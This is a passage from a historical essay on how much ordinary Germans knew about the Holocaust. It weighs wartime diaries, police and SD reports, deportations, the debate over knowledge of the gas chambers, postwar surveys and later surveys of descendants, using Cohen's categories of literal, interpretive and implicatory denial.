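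These files can still correct the mood reports. Wolf Gruner, whose work Schrafstetter and Steinweis summarise, went through the logs of almost three hundred Berlin police precincts and many trial records, and found people who condemned the pogrom out of moral outrage and concern for the victims. Historians have often stressed that Germans objected to the destruction of property, but people may have complained about broken glass because it was safer than stating their real objection. Berlin was an unusually left-wing city, however, so its residents' reactions may not have been typical of Germany.

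Newspapers and speeches at least show what any German could have read. The regime kept the details of the killing secret but announced its aim. In January 1939 Hitler prophesied the destruction of the Jews of Europe if there was another world war. In 1942 he referred to this prophecy in public at least four times, and newspapers printed it. Readers may not have taken it literally, since the Nazis had been using violent language about Jews for twenty years.

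Allied broadcasts and leaflets raise a similar difficulty. On 17 December 1942 the Allied governments issued a joint declaration on the murder of the Jews. The BBC's German service broadcast the news, and aircraft dropped leaflets about it. In the lecture *Ordinary Germans and the ‘Final Solution’*, the historian Richard Evans cites an estimate that 15 million Germans were listening to the BBC by then, although courts could punish serious cases with death. He concludes that they can have had few doubts about what was happening. This conclusion seems too strong, because people don't always believe a report they hear, just as Frankfurter could not believe Karski even face to face.

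### The deportations

Almost everyone knew that the regime was deporting the Jews. In Hamburg, the former schoolteacher Luise Solmitz wrote in November 1941 that passengers on her train were craning their necks to see a new group of deportees. In Lemgo, a crowd gathered in July 1942 to watch the last transport leave, and even some party members said deportation was too hard on families who had lived there for generations.

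People could also see what the deported had left behind. In *Völkermord und Volksgemeinschaft*, Herbert (2019) reports that at least 100,000 people in Hamburg bought something at the auctions of Jewish property. The lots included lamps, crockery and children's toys, and the auctioneers openly advertised where the goods came from. People who bought these household goods presumably did not expect the owners to return.

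Some people realised very early that the journey would be deadly. In December 1941, two months after systematic deportations from Germany began, the SD office in Minden reported that some locals objected to sending Jews east in winter because they thought a great many would not survive the transport. Another report from Minden that month described a rumour that Jews who could work were sent to factories in Warsaw, while the Germans shot the old and the sick.

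Bajohr finds three kinds of public reaction. A minority cheered, or complained that the authorities were too soft. In Bielefeld some passers-by were astonished that the city had provided comfortable buses to take the Jews to the station. Others objected, usually on humanitarian grounds such as age or the weather, but avoided criticising the policy as a whole. A much larger group showed no reaction that a reporter could record.

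Germans could use the official words "evacuation" and "resettlement" as a form of interpretive denial. In November 1941 a neighbour could have sincerely believed these words. Believing them took more effort a year later, when no letters had come and soldiers were telling stories.

### Shootings in the East

On 28 October 1941 Friedrich Kellner, a court official in the small town of Laubach, wrote down what a soldier on leave had seen in occupied Poland. Naked Jewish men and women stood in front of a long ditch while Ukrainians, on SS orders, shot them in the base of the skull. The killers filled in the ditch while people in it were still screaming. Schrafstetter and Steinweis argue that if this information reached Kellner in Laubach, it was available to millions of others. Those others may not all have been as willing to hear it as Kellner, who loathed the regime and was ready to believe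 the worst of it. An admirer of Hitler might have changed the subject before hearing about the shootings.

Victor Klemperer, a Jewish professor in Dresden, escaped deportation because his wife was not Jewish. In January 1942 he noted a rumour that the Germans had shot deported Jews in Riga as they left the train. The rumour was close to the truth. A few weeks earlier, the SS had shot a whole trainload of Berlin Jews there on arrival. Klemperer later wrote that he had heard of the killings too often, and from "too many consistent Aryan sources", to take them for a legend. He had more reason than most Germans to listen to such stories, but his sources show that non-Jewish Germans were passing them on.

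Karl Dürckefälden, an engineer in Celle, had no special access either. In July 1942 he noted three occasions when the fate of the deported Jews came up in everyday conversation. His brother-in-law had travelled as far as the Dnieper in Ukraine and spoken to people who had seen shootings. One described the killing of 118 Jews who were no longer fit for work. On the way home the brother-in-law heard of two mass graves, one with 50,000 bodies and the other 80,000.

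The authorities knew about this talk. In March 1942 the SD reported that soldiers back from Poland were saying openly that large numbers of Jews were being killed there, and in April it recorded a story around Erfurt that the victims had to dig their own graves. On 9 October 1942 the Party Chancellery, which ran the Nazi Party's central administration, complained about discussions of "very harsh measures" against the Jews in the East. It blamed men on leave who had been able to observe the measures themselves. This is unusually good evidence because the officials had nothing to gain by exaggerating the leak and described the soldiers as witnesses.

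Many people witnessed the mass shootings. Herbert describes a Sunday in October 1941 when German police shot more than 10,000 Jews at the cemetery in Stanislau, in occupied Galicia. Employees of every German office in the town, including the savings bank and the labour office, helped form the cordon. Soldiers and railwaymen came to watch and took photographs. In several trials after the war, witnesses described home movies of such shootings that members of the civil administration had made and shown to people in Germany. Allied intelligence secretly recorded captured soldiers describing shootings to one another.

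Someone who knew of one mass shooting did not necessarily know of a plan to kill every Jew in Europe. Bankier (1990), in *The Germans and the Holocaust*, concludes from diaries, testimonies and letters sent abroad that large sections of the population knew or suspected what was happening, but that even opponents of the Nazis who looked for information did not grasp its scale. Someone who heard about a single shooting could take it for a reprisal against partisans or the work of one brutal commander. This may have been an honest mistake the first time, but by the third or fourth story it begins to look like interpretive denial.

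### How far people knew about gas

The gas chambers were much easier to hide than the shootings. The camps stood away from large towns, the killing took place behind barbed wire, and most German troops were elsewhere. A soldier on leave could describe a shooting he had watched, but hardly anyone came home on leave from Bełżec to describe the gassings.

In June 1942 the Swiss consul general in Cologne, Franz-Rudolf von Weiss, told his superiors about a trainload of Jews from the city. His informant assumed that they had been *vergast*, gassed, since nobody had heard from them. Because the consul did not explain the word, Bajohr infers that it was already widespread. One word in a diplomat's report is weak evidence for that, especially as the informant worked on Jewish affairs for the Germans and was himself guessing.

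The special court in Munich dealt with at least two cases involving people who had spoken of Jews being gassed. In 1943 a woman, citing foreign radio, told a neighbour that Jewish women and children were being killed with gas. In 1944 the court heard the case of a furniture remover from Augsburg who had called Hitler a mass murderer and said that Hitler had Jews loaded into a wagon and gassed.

Historians disagree about how typical such people were. Bankier thought that by 1943 Germans were widely discussing gas as a method of killing, though often with the details wrong. Fritzsche (2008) answered in *The Holocaust and the knowledge of murder* that there is little evidence of public or even semi-public knowledge of Auschwitz or the gas chambers. He thought that people pictured the killings as shootings, and that most knew about Babi Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where the Germans shot more than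 33,000 Jews in two days in September 1941, but not about Auschwitz.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Longerich notes that Bankier also found relatively little concrete information about the extermination camps. Bankier took the differing rumours about gas as a sign that people were filling gaps in their knowledge with imagination. Some rumours described Jews being gassed in railway wagons inside tunnels, a method the Nazis did not use. Ian Kershaw found that people in western Germany rarely mentioned the camps by name, while people nearer Poland did so more often. Even Klemperer fits Fritzsche's account fairly well. He first wrote of "Auschwitz (or something like it)" in March 1942, as the most dreadful of the concentration camps, and by October he was calling it a swift-working slaughterhouse. He understood that people sent there died quickly, but apparently did not know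 how.

Fritzsche probably has the stronger argument, so many Germans had probably heard about shootings but never about gas chambers.

### The Dutch diaries

Some historians have gone further and treated the Holocaust as common knowledge throughout Europe. The Dutch historian Bart van der Boom tested this on 164 diaries from the occupied Netherlands. At first sight the diaries confirm it. He writes on OUPblog that 67 of the diarists used words such as "destruction" or "extermination" for what was happening to the Jews, and that Dutch radio from London used similar terms from the summer of 1942.

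But van der Boom doubts that the diarists meant what we mean by these words. In the abstract of *The Auschwitz reservation*, his article on the diaries, he writes that Dutch people may have understood the genocidal intent, but not what "annihilation" meant in practice. They imagined hard labour, hunger and disease, which would take years to kill everyone, and they thought the Germans would lose the war first. Only 35 of the 164 diarists mentioned gas, and several of those did not believe it. One of them, a notary called Kruisinga, had heard many rumours about gassing but still complained that it would be easier to summon the ghost of Julius Caesar than to get a letter from a Jewish client in a labour camp.

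The best evidence for this reading comes from the Jewish diarists, who had every reason to want the truth. Half of them described the destination of the trains as a great unknown. Many could not decide whether hiding was more dangerous than deportation, and van der Boom argues that nobody who expected to die on arrival would have hesitated. Duitsland Instituut quotes him as saying that most Dutch people did not believe that the Germans killed deported Jews on arrival at the camps. He told Bongers (2012), in *Crumbling guilt*, that some of his students suspected him of trying to excuse terrible deeds, but that most of them changed their minds after reading the diaries.

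Critics object that van der Boom treats Jews and their non-Jewish neighbours too much alike. A Jew who misjudged the danger lost his life, while a policeman who made the same mistake had helped to put him on the train. Victims may also cling to hope for reasons that don't apply to anyone else. Reviewers have also pointed out that diarists are not representative of any population.

The Dutch results can't simply be applied to Germany either. Only about a dozen of the 164 diarists mentioned mass shootings, which Germans knew most about, probably because the Netherlands did not have millions of men coming home on leave from the East. Dutch people had heard the word "extermination" on the radio, but Germans had often heard about the shootings from a relative. The diaries are a good reason not to treat every strong word as evidence of knowledge, but this caution applies much less to Germans who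 had heard an eyewitness.

### Goebbels and the counter-accusation

When the Allies publicised the murders in December 1942, Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, decided against a literal denial. According to Evans, he told his staff that there was no question of refuting the "Jewish atrocity claims", even in part, and instructed them to publicise British and American acts of violence instead. Once every side was accusing every other side of atrocities, he expected the general clamour to push the subject off the agenda.

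Evans thinks Goebbels knew that a denial would be futile because the murder was already an open secret. A detailed rebuttal would also have meant repeating the charges to Germans who had not heard them.

The tactic, which Sykes and Matza would have called condemning the condemners, mainly encouraged implicatory denial. A listener could accept that Germans were murdering Jews but conclude that, since all sides did terrible things in war, these murders were no reason to be especially troubled. Other listeners could take the clamour as a sign that all atrocity stories were propaganda, and so reach literal denial without any official telling them the story was false.

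Nazi publicity about Soviet killings sometimes led Germans to bring up the murder of the Jews. In the spring of 1943, Goebbels heavily publicized the graves at Katyn, where the Soviets had shot thousands of Polish officers. In June, the Party Chancellery in Munich reported that "clerical groups" in Bavaria were saying the SS had used similar methods of butchery against the Jews. In November 1944, after newspapers printed pictures of German civilians killed by the Red Army in East Prussia, the SD in Stuttgart recorded people from all classes asking, "Have we not murdered thousands of Jews?" The people in Stuttgart acknowledged the killing and called it murder, which is neither literal nor interpretive denial.

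Many people connected the bombing with the persecution of the Jews. In August 1943 some people in Bavaria were saying that the bombers had spared Würzburg because nobody had burned a synagogue there, while others expected an attack because the last Jew had recently left. Bajohr argues that such talk reflected a bad conscience mixed with fear of punishment after the defeat at Stalingrad. Fritzsche, by contrast, argues that the bombing eroded people's knowledge of the Holocaust and fed fantasies of Jewish revenge. The remarks about Würzburg support both views. The speakers felt that Germans had done something to deserve the bombs, but some apparently also believed that Jews were choosing the targets.

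Bajohr is uneasy about this reckoning because people were already setting their own dead against the murdered Jews, as if the air raids had made up for the murders. They acknowledged the killing, but this way of excusing it was implicatory denial. Evans adds that from 1943 Germans were preparing to escape retribution by denying all knowledge of the genocide. No document shows the same person saying "we have murdered thousands of Jews" in 1944 and "we knew nothing" in 1946. If anyone did say both, the second statement was a lie, and we don't need a theory of half-knowledge to explain it.

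### The quarrel over silence

Remarks like these are rare. The mood reports contain surprisingly little about the murder of the Jews, and historians have argued for decades about what that means.

Kershaw, whose early work Longerich summarises, attributed it to indifference. He thought that most Germans shared the common prejudices against Jews and approved of legal restrictions, but disliked violence and were uninterested most of the time. In his view, propaganda had made Jews abstract to them without making them hate Jews passionately, and this abstraction left the fanatics free to act.

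Otto Dov Kulka and Aron Rodrigue objected that "indifference" was too mild a term. They argued that people widely agreed the "Jewish question" had to be solved somehow and were content to let the regime decide how. Kulka pointed to the keen interest in taking over Jewish homes. He and Rodrigue called this apparent indifference "passive complicity". Kershaw replied that this went too far. Longerich agrees with Kershaw and calls the Kulka–Rodrigue thesis largely speculative, because it depends on reading a great deal into an absence of evidence.

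The two readings have different implications for Cohen's scheme. If Kulka and Rodrigue are right, most Germans endorsed the aim and were wilfully ignorant of the method, so they had little to deny until 1945, when they needed an account to give the Americans. If Kershaw is right, many people had not thought about the matter enough to deny anything. But people can also lose interest in a subject because it is uncomfortable, and that would be implicatory denial. Historians cannot use the mood reports to distinguish this from simple indifference, because in both cases the informant had nothing to record.

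Bankier's explanation, the third, is closest to Cohen's own. He thought that most people consciously avoided learning more because they did not want to admit their part in a wrong, and that they persuaded themselves that ignorance would protect them from revenge. If he was right, this was wilful ignorance, maintained partly so that people could later make a literal denial. The explanation fits Walb's missing diary entries well, but it is a claim about motives, which is hard to test because few people record why they didn't ask.

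Longerich doubts that Germans had a collective opinion. People could grumble to friends or fellow parishioners, but the dictatorship kept them from finding out whether strangers agreed, so shared views had little chance to form. On this view, most of those who stayed silent have to be left unclassified in Cohen's typology, which is probably the soundest conclusion, though the least satisfying.

In a speech to senior SS men at Posen on 4 October 1943, Himmler mocked the party comrades who said that exterminating the Jews was in the programme and would be done. Then, he said, eighty million worthy Germans came along, each with "his decent Jew". Evans takes this as evidence that most Germans were at least ambivalent about the murders, though his lecture misdates the passage to May 1944.

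Himmler was flattering killers by contrasting them with soft-hearted civilians, so he had a motive to exaggerate. Still, the type of civilian he describes is believable, and such a person is hard to put in a single category because he endorses the policy but objects to it in the one case where he can picture the victim.

Himmler endorsed the killing in that speech and denied little about it. He spoke of hundreds of corpses lying side by side, called the killing a praiseworthy page of German history, and congratulated his men on having remained decent. But he also said that nobody would ever write that page, and Evans infers that he knew most of humanity would see a crime. Two days later he repeated much of the speech to regional party leaders, with Goebbels present, to make sure that none of them could later say they hadn't known.

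### Fear

Evans explains the silence more simply, as the result of fear. During the war the regime could execute people for spreading gossip about its leaders or, in serious cases, even for jokes. Executions rose to around 15,000, and about half of the victims were German civilians. From late October 1941 the police had orders to arrest any German who was friendly to a Jew in public, and to send the Jew to a concentration camp. So even a kind person had good reason to look away, because a handshake could lead to the other man's death.

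Someone who kept quiet for this reason and knew the killing was wrong was not in denial. They might well speak once the danger had passed.

Fear does not explain everything, though. In the summer of 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, preached publicly against the murder of disabled people, and the regime halted the gassings rather than arrest him. Many Germans had relatives at risk in that programme. Galen never spoke up for the Jews, even in private, although at least one Jew asked him for help. The Protestant bishop Theophil Wurm did protest, condemning the "measures of annihilation" in letters, and the regime banned him from writing or speaking in public. The regime sent many ordinary priests who criticised it to concentration camps. Well-known bishops could take risks that factory workers couldn't, but hardly any bishops took them for the Jews.

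Fear also explains why people did not protest at the station, but not why 100,000 people attended the Hamburg auctions, since nobody punished those who stayed at home. If fear alone explained the silence about the deportations, people should have been just as quiet about the pogrom of 1938, when the Gestapo was already collecting the names of critics. But the research service of the German parliament notes that people reacted very differently to the two events. The historian Robert Gellately reads the later silence as tacit consent, while others, including Longerich and Bajohr, point to the pressures of war and dictatorship.

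Over time, fear may also lead to denial. In March 1940 the exiled Social Democrats, who gathered reports from supporters inside Germany, wrote that terror was making people conform even in their thinking, so that "they no longer dare to bring themselves to account". People who hide an opinion for several years may find it easier to stop holding it. The exiles wanted to believe that support for Hitler was superficial, so they may have overstated the effect of terror.

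The letters of Franz Josef Schöningh, which Herbert discusses, show how these explanations can combine in one man. Schöningh was a Catholic editor who despised the Nazis. To avoid military service, he became deputy head of a district in occupied Galicia in 1941. His duties included drawing up lists of Jews for deportation and directing the Ukrainian police who closed the streets and had the graves dug. While he was in the town of Tarnopol, the Germans sent about 12,000 Jews from its ghetto to Bełżec and shot thousands more nearby.

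Schöningh cannot have been ignorant of this, and Herbert does not think he was a fanatical antisemite. Fear probably played some part, since losing the post might have meant being sent to the front, but it didn't stop him from showing his contempt for the Nazis, which did him no harm. He engaged in interpretive denial when he wrote to his wife that he would achieve the "delicate" resettlement of the Jews with hardness but without cruelty. In July 1942 he happened to see a group of Jews whom his own office had selected for the death camp, and told her that he thought he was dreaming. Herbert believes that Schöningh saw himself as a neutral observer throughout. When the war ended he was in his hunting lodge on Lake Starnberg, pleased that he had never fought for Hitler as a soldier.

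## What Germans told interviewers and pollsters after the war

Historians of Nazi Germany largely lack opinion polls, which, as Bajohr notes, are an ordinary source on public opinion in a democracy. After 1945 pollsters could ask Germans what they had known, and respondents no longer had to fear the Gestapo. But they had a new reason to be careful, because anyone who admitted knowing about the murders could expect to be asked what they had done.

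### Johnson and Reuband's survey

The American historian Eric Johnson and the German sociologist Karl-Heinz Reuband spent about ten years on the question. *What we knew* (Johnson and Reuband, 2005) combines a survey with long interviews. They surveyed non-Jewish residents of Cologne, Krefeld, Dresden and Berlin between 1994 and 1999, and questioned Jews who had lived under the Nazis. *Difficult knowledge*, Goldsmith's critical review of the book, gives the numbers as about 3,000 non-Jewish Germans and 500 Jews, while a library description gives a total of 4,000.

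The non-Jewish Germans answered long, anonymous questionnaires by post. Interviewers then spoke at length to a small number of them, and the book includes some of these conversations.

The interviews vary widely. Some people said they had known nothing about the death camps, but Adam Grolsch described watching the slaughter of 25,000 Jewish men, women and children at Pinsk in October 1942. Walter Sanders, a communications officer on the Russian front, said he had told relatives and friends about atrocities when he came home on leave. He also remembered people saying "everywhere in Germany" that if you weren't careful you would go up the chimney.

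Sanders is a reliable witness to what he saw and told his family, but less reliable on what all Germans were saying. He took the saying as a sign that people knew about the gassing, but they could have used it without having heard of a gas chamber, because concentration camps inside Germany, such as Buchenwald, also had crematoria.

The Jewish interviewees were often certain that their neighbours had known. Hannelore Mahler, deported from Krefeld in September 1944, recalled that the Germans marched the town's Jews past a church just as people were coming out of Sunday Mass. Ernst Levin, deported from Breslau to Auschwitz in 1943, said the Germans "knew that the Jews were vanishing", and that those who claimed never to have heard anything were lying. Their testimony is strong evidence that people knew about the deportations, but much weaker evidence that they knew what happened to the deportees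 on arrival.

Goldsmith found many faults in the study. The book does not reprint the questionnaires, some interviewers knew little about Nazi Germany, and they did not follow up on remarkable answers. These are serious complaints, especially the first, because a small change in wording could greatly change the results. Dresden is in the south-east, and in the last free elections the Nazis did best in the Protestant north and east, so Goldsmith is wrong to object that all four cities were in the north and that Nazi support was strongest in the south. A more important limitation is that the survey covered only cities, so it provides little evidence about villages.

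Other reviewers were more impressed. The publisher of Johnson and Reuband's paperback edition (2006) quotes Richard Evans calling the project "remarkable for its scope and sophistication". Publishers choose such quotations to sell books, but Evans knows the subject well.

### A third or a half

Reuband and Johnson both conclude that millions of Germans knew about the murder of the Jews while it was happening, but they disagree about how many. Reuband thinks about a third of the population knew, and Johnson thinks about half, according to Times Higher Education's *Up in smoke goes the lie that the Holocaust was a big secret* (2006).

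Johnson and Reuband worked from the same replies, but Johnson thinks Reuband's estimate understates what the whole population knew. Two-thirds of the people in the sample were still teenagers when the war broke out, and the older respondents had been much more aware of the murders at the time.

We can work out how big the age difference has to be for Johnson to be right. Suppose that Reuband's third is simply the average for the sample. Since the younger group made up two-thirds of it:

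⅔ × (share of the younger group who knew) + ⅓ × (share of the older group who knew) = ⅓

If 25 per cent of the younger group knew, then 50 per cent of the older group must have known. We then weight each group by its share of the people in wartime Germany who were old enough to follow such news, most of whom had been adults in 1939. If those adults made up roughly 80 per cent, the corrected estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 25 = 45 per cent.

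Other combinations would produce the same average in the sample but different results for the country:

| Younger group who knew | Older group who knew | Average in the sample | Corrected estimate for Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 30% | 40% | 33% | 38% |
| 25% | 50% | 33% | 45% |
| 20% | 60% | 33% | 52% |

These shares are illustrations, not survey results. For the overall share to reach one half, the older respondents must have been more than two and a half times as likely to know as the younger ones. This is possible, since adults could hear things from workmates and drinking companions, and may have kept the worst stories from children. But "teenager when the war broke out" includes someone who was nineteen in 1939 and serving in Ukraine two years later. If the older group were about twice as likely to know, the overall share would be between 40 and 50 percent.

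No correction can make up for the absence of people who died before the surveys. A man who was 45 in 1941 would have been about a hundred by then. Even the "older" respondents had mostly been in their twenties or early thirties during the war, so the surveys could include hardly anyone who had run a government office or commanded a regiment.

### Knowing and admitting

The age correction assumes that people told the truth. But people's answers about whether they knew also depend on whether they remember knowing and are willing to say so.

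If 100 of 300 people surveyed say they knew about the murders at the time, the true number could be higher or lower. Perhaps 150 knew (50 per cent), and a third of them have forgotten or are hiding it. Or perhaps only 78 knew (26 per cent) and all of them say so, along with 22 others who learned of the murders later and now believe they knew at the time. We cannot tell from the replies alone which is right.

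Most of the denials would be true even if a third of the people who knew had hidden or forgotten it. Of the 200 people who said they didn't know, 150 would be right, so an old man in Cologne who said he hadn't known would have a three in four chance of being right. This calculation covers only people who had definite knowledge of the murders. If we also count those who had merely heard something, many more of the denials look doubtful.

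Several things distort the replies, some raising the estimate of how many Germans knew of the killings and others lowering it. Forgetting lowers it. Someone who watched a mass shooting is unlikely to forget it, but someone who overheard a rumour on a tram in 1942 could easily have forgotten it fifty years later. A person who has forgotten the rumour and says "I didn't know" makes a literal denial that is false but sincere.

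Hindsight mostly raises the estimate of how many Germans knew about the Holocaust. After the war Germans saw films of the camps and read about trials, and some may have come to believe they had known these things during the war. A woman who had wondered in 1943 why no letters came from her deported neighbours might remember, by 1995, that she had known they were dead. Hindsight can also lower the estimate, because once people had learned about Auschwitz, a story about one shooting near Minsk might no longer seem like knowledge of the Holocaust.

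Shame lowers the estimate, because admitting knowledge invites blame. Some of the most ashamed people may also have thrown the questionnaire away. By the 1990s a few people may have exaggerated what they had known, out of pride in being honest where others were not, but this was probably much less common.

The survivors' age also lowers the estimate, as Johnson argues, and so does the pattern of deaths. Millions of German soldiers died, a large share of them on the eastern front, where men were most likely to have seen shootings. Women also live longer than men, and far fewer women had been there. All of these influences except hindsight lower the estimate, so Reuband's figure of a third looks more like a minimum than a midpoint, though strong enough hindsight could still make it too high.

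Reuband (2008), in *Die Leserschaft des "Stürmer" im Dritten Reich*, provides some evidence about how much shame affects such surveys. It compares the anonymous postal surveys with a face-to-face survey from 1985. Both asked whether people had once supported National Socialism. Men's and women's answers differed by 18 to 21 percentage points in the postal surveys, but by only 6 in the face-to-face survey, which covered large cities.

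Reuband's explanation is that people understate embarrassing things more in face-to-face interviews. If the group with more to admit also understates more, the two groups' answers will look alike. The surveys were about ten years apart and covered different places, so the comparison is not conclusive. But it suggests that Johnson and Reuband were right to survey people by post, and that estimates from personal interviews would probably have been lower still.

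### What people admitted in 1946 and 1949

Surveys from the first years after the war have a great advantage because the respondents had not had fifty years to forget. They also included the middle-aged people whom Johnson and Reuband could no longer reach.

In February 1946, pollsters in the American zone of occupation asked people whether they had read Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Seven per cent said they had read all of it and 16 per cent some of it. Among former members of the Nazi Party, 46 per cent said they had read all or some of it, so more than half told their occupiers that they had read none. Some were surely lying, but others may have been telling the truth, since the book is long and tedious and many people don't read all the books they own.

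In 1949 the Institut für Demoskopie, a polling institute, interviewed 1,915 West Germans face to face. Reuband calls this the first survey of how a cross-section of the population looked back on National Socialism and the persecution of the Jews. One question was whether people had ever read *Der Stürmer*, a lurid weekly almost entirely about Jews. The Nazis displayed it in cases at tram stops, in factory canteens and even near churches.

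Fifty-seven per cent said they had read it. Some openly said they had enjoyed it. One said he had read it with growing enthusiasm, and another that it was always "so nicely creepy". Four years after the war, many Germans were evidently willing to tell a stranger that they had read violent antisemitic propaganda. Reuband points out that the interviewers had lived through the same years and might well have shared the respondents' views, which would have made it easier to say such things to them.

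Another 38 per cent said they had not read the paper. Some of them explained that the pictures were too revolting or that the paper was much too smutty for them, so they must have looked at it. They were not necessarily lying, since glancing at a page in disgust is arguably not reading. But Reuband concludes that the true share of readers was higher than 57 per cent.

The results by age also bear on the argument between Johnson and Reuband. In 1949, 57 per cent of people under thirty said they had read *Der Stürmer* at least once, compared with 64 per cent of those aged 30 to 49 and 59 per cent of those aged 50 to 64. The under-thirties, whose generation later made up most of the 1990s sample, had been almost as exposed to this propaganda as their elders, partly because schools and the Hitler Youth gave it to them. But nobody gave teenagers reports of mass shootings, so they could still have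 known much less than their elders about the murders.

Germans also seem to have been honest about party membership. Reuband notes that a survey right after the war produced a fairly accurate estimate of how many people had been party members. But lying about membership was risky because the party had kept records. No office had a record of who had heard about Babi Yar, so people could safely deny having heard about it. Their openness about newspapers and party membership is therefore only weak evidence that they were equally open about the murders.

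### Hearing without knowing

The people who looked at *Der Stürmer* but "didn't read" it resemble those who had heard about the murders but "didn't know". Longerich interprets "we knew nothing about that" by distinguishing between knowing and having heard. He adds that people often say the sentence firmly or even indignantly. They are answering an accusation, real or suspected, that they shared in the knowledge or the guilt. When asked again, they say that they *really* knew nothing.

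Longerich suggests that Germans who said they had known nothing about "that" could have meant the horror of the extermination camps, mass death in the ghettos and labour camps, the deportations, or the full extent of the persecution. A single percentage of Germans who "knew" hides these differences, so a further question about what "that" refers to would be more useful.

Longerich also allows that the sentence may be partly sincere, because rumours, hints and scraps of information reached people but never formed a complete picture. The villagers near Mauthausen whom Gordon Horwitz interviewed said much the same about the smoke they saw and the rumours they heard. One of them could have answered "no" to a survey question about whether he had known of mass murder at the time, and "yes" to one about whether he had seen smoke, without contradicting anything he told Horwitz.

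This excuse is more convincing for some people than for others. A soldier's cousin in Hamburg had to connect a story from Ukraine with the disappearance of her neighbours. People in Mauthausen had the camp, the smoke and the rumours in one place, and could have connected them without much thought. But living near a concentration camp also gave them good reason to be afraid of asking questions.

Johnson and Reuband's interviews contain similar answers. One German said that the disappearance of the Jews was not something "we took notice of officially". The word "officially" strongly suggests that people noticed unofficially, but Goldsmith complains that the interviewer didn't ask about it. Another interviewee, Herbert Lutz, said of the shootings and gassings that people "just did not want to believe it", which implies that they had heard about them. His remark fits Bankier's view that most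 Germans avoided learning more, although Lutz was describing other people, and nobody can be sure what they wanted.

Cohen writes in his preface that people react as if they do not know what they know. He opens the book with a line from the Chinese philosopher Wang Yang-ming, "To know and not to act is not to know." This is admirable as a moral demand but would be useless as a survey definition, because almost nobody in Germany would count as having known, including the soldiers who photographed the shootings. A pollster needs a simpler standard, such as whether a person had heard that Germans were killing Jews in large numbers and had thought it was probably true.

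Publishers Weekly's *WHAT WE KNEW* recalls that Germans who said "we didn't know" often added that, if they had known and tried to do something, the Nazis would have killed them too. The second claim is an implicatory denial to fall back on if the first, a literal denial, fails. Johnson and Reuband's survey casts some doubt on the second claim, since most respondents said that fear of arrest had not been part of their daily lives. But they may still have been right that resistance would be dangerous, because people who do what a dictatorship wants have little reason to fear its police.

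### What later generations believe about their families

Most Germans who could answer for themselves have now died, and researchers have turned to surveying their descendants. A team at Bielefeld University runs the MEMO surveys on how people in Germany remember the Nazi period. For *Multidimensional Remembrance Monitor*, Papendick, Rees and colleagues (2021) interviewed 1,000 people by telephone. On average, respondents thought that 54.1 per cent of Germans had known about the systematic murders. This is close to Johnson's estimate, but it measures only what people believed seventy-five years later.

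Germans were less ready to believe bad things about their own relatives than about Germans in general. In the 2020 survey, 23.2 per cent of respondents said they had perpetrators among their ancestors, while 32.2 per cent said an ancestor had helped potential victims. Yet they estimated that 33.6 per cent of all Germans had been perpetrators and only 15.4 per cent had helped potential victims.

Everyone has several ancestors and needs only one rescuer among them to answer yes, so the share of respondents reporting a rescuer could be twice the share of rescuers in the population without anyone inventing one. If each respondent had just two unrelated ancestors in Germany at the time, the respondents' own estimates imply that about 28 per cent should have had a rescuer in the family, which is not far from the 32.2 per cent who reported one. The same estimates imply that about 56 per cent should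 have had a perpetrator in the family, but only 23.2 per cent reported one.

Some respondents had no ancestors in Germany during the Nazi period (16.4 per cent in the following year's survey). Allowing for them lowers the expected share with a perpetrator in the family to about 47 per cent, still twice the reported figure. So the perpetrators missing from family histories are more striking than the extra rescuers, at least if respondents' guesses about the whole population were roughly right. However, they may have greatly overestimated the number of rescuers.

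These descendants are not necessarily in denial. A grandfather who took part in a shooting might have told his children only about the cold and the food. If so, his descendants were honestly ignorant because of his silence or literal denial. They could have looked for his records, and some may have preferred not to, but most people do not investigate their grandparents.

About a quarter of respondents said they could understand Germans not wanting to know anything about the regime's crimes. In 2019, 95.4 per cent named fear of punishment, the explanation that reflects least badly on a grandparent, as a key reason why the population did nothing. Johnson and Reuband's elderly respondents gave fear a far less prominent role in their own lives.

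*Multidimensionaler Erinnerungsmonitor 2025* (Walter, Rees and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in beliefs about wealth. In an online survey of 3,000 people in October 2024, 19.3 per cent agreed that the wealth of many families still rests on crimes from the Nazi period, but only 2.8 per cent said this of their own family. Among employees whose firms already existed in the Nazi period, about 29 per cent thought that many companies owed their wealth to Nazi crimes, and 8 per cent thought that their own did.

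The two beliefs are compatible, since "many" families may still be a small minority. The certainty seems harder to justify. Nearly 80 per cent *strongly* rejected the idea that their own family's wealth came from Nazi crimes, and so many people are unlikely to have checked.

For the first time in the series, more people agreed than disagreed that it was time to draw a line under the past. Walter and colleagues warn that the earlier surveys were by telephone and people may answer differently online, so part of the change could come from the method. Wanting to draw a line can be an implicatory denial if the speaker accepts what happened but wants it to have no further consequences. Someone may also want to draw a line because they think people born in 1990 have nothing to answer for.

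The question about wealth is also too broad to identify most of the ordinary people who profited, such as the buyers at the Hamburg auctions of Jewish property. A family that still has a lamp from one of those sales can truthfully say that its wealth does not rest on Nazi crimes, and by now it may not know where the lamp came from.

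## How people who took part in atrocities spoke about them

A policeman who had shot people at the edge of a pit could hardly claim he had only heard rumours, but he could say that he had had no choice, that the victims were partisans or, to the right listener, that he had enjoyed it. Perpetrators wrote letters and memoirs, and gave statements to investigators, with a particular audience in mind, such as a prosecutor or a wife at home. They adjusted their words to that audience, so historians have to be careful about treating those words as evidence of what the perpetrators thought. The social psychologist Harald Welzer complains about this problem in a passage from *Soldaten*, IIT Kanpur's online page of extracts.

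### Prisoners who thought nobody was listening

During the war, British and American intelligence officers hid microphones in the quarters of captured Germans, hoping to pick up military secrets. The historian Sönke Neitzel found the British transcripts in London in 2001 and later a larger American collection in Washington, about 150,000 pages in all. In *Soldaten*, Neitzel and Welzer (2012) used them to reconstruct how soldiers talked about the war among themselves. In an interview for their publisher, Penguin Random House, they said there were 14,000 prisoners, from every branch of the armed forces. Very few suspected that anyone was listening, and those who did still talked about atrocities.

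The murder of the Jews came up in only 0.2 per cent of the conversations, according to the historian Christopher Browning, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books. But the men who did mention it often went into detail. Major General Walter Bruns described people waiting to be shot outside Riga in a queue a kilometre and a half long, and remembered one woman's flame-coloured chemise. A sailor, Horst Minnieur, told a crewmate about a Jewish woman who cleaned his barracks in Vilnius and had studied at Göttingen. One day she called out to him from a passing column that she was going to be shot. He thought at first that she was joking, then rode ahead on his motorcycle and found that it was true. He said it was "just her bad luck".

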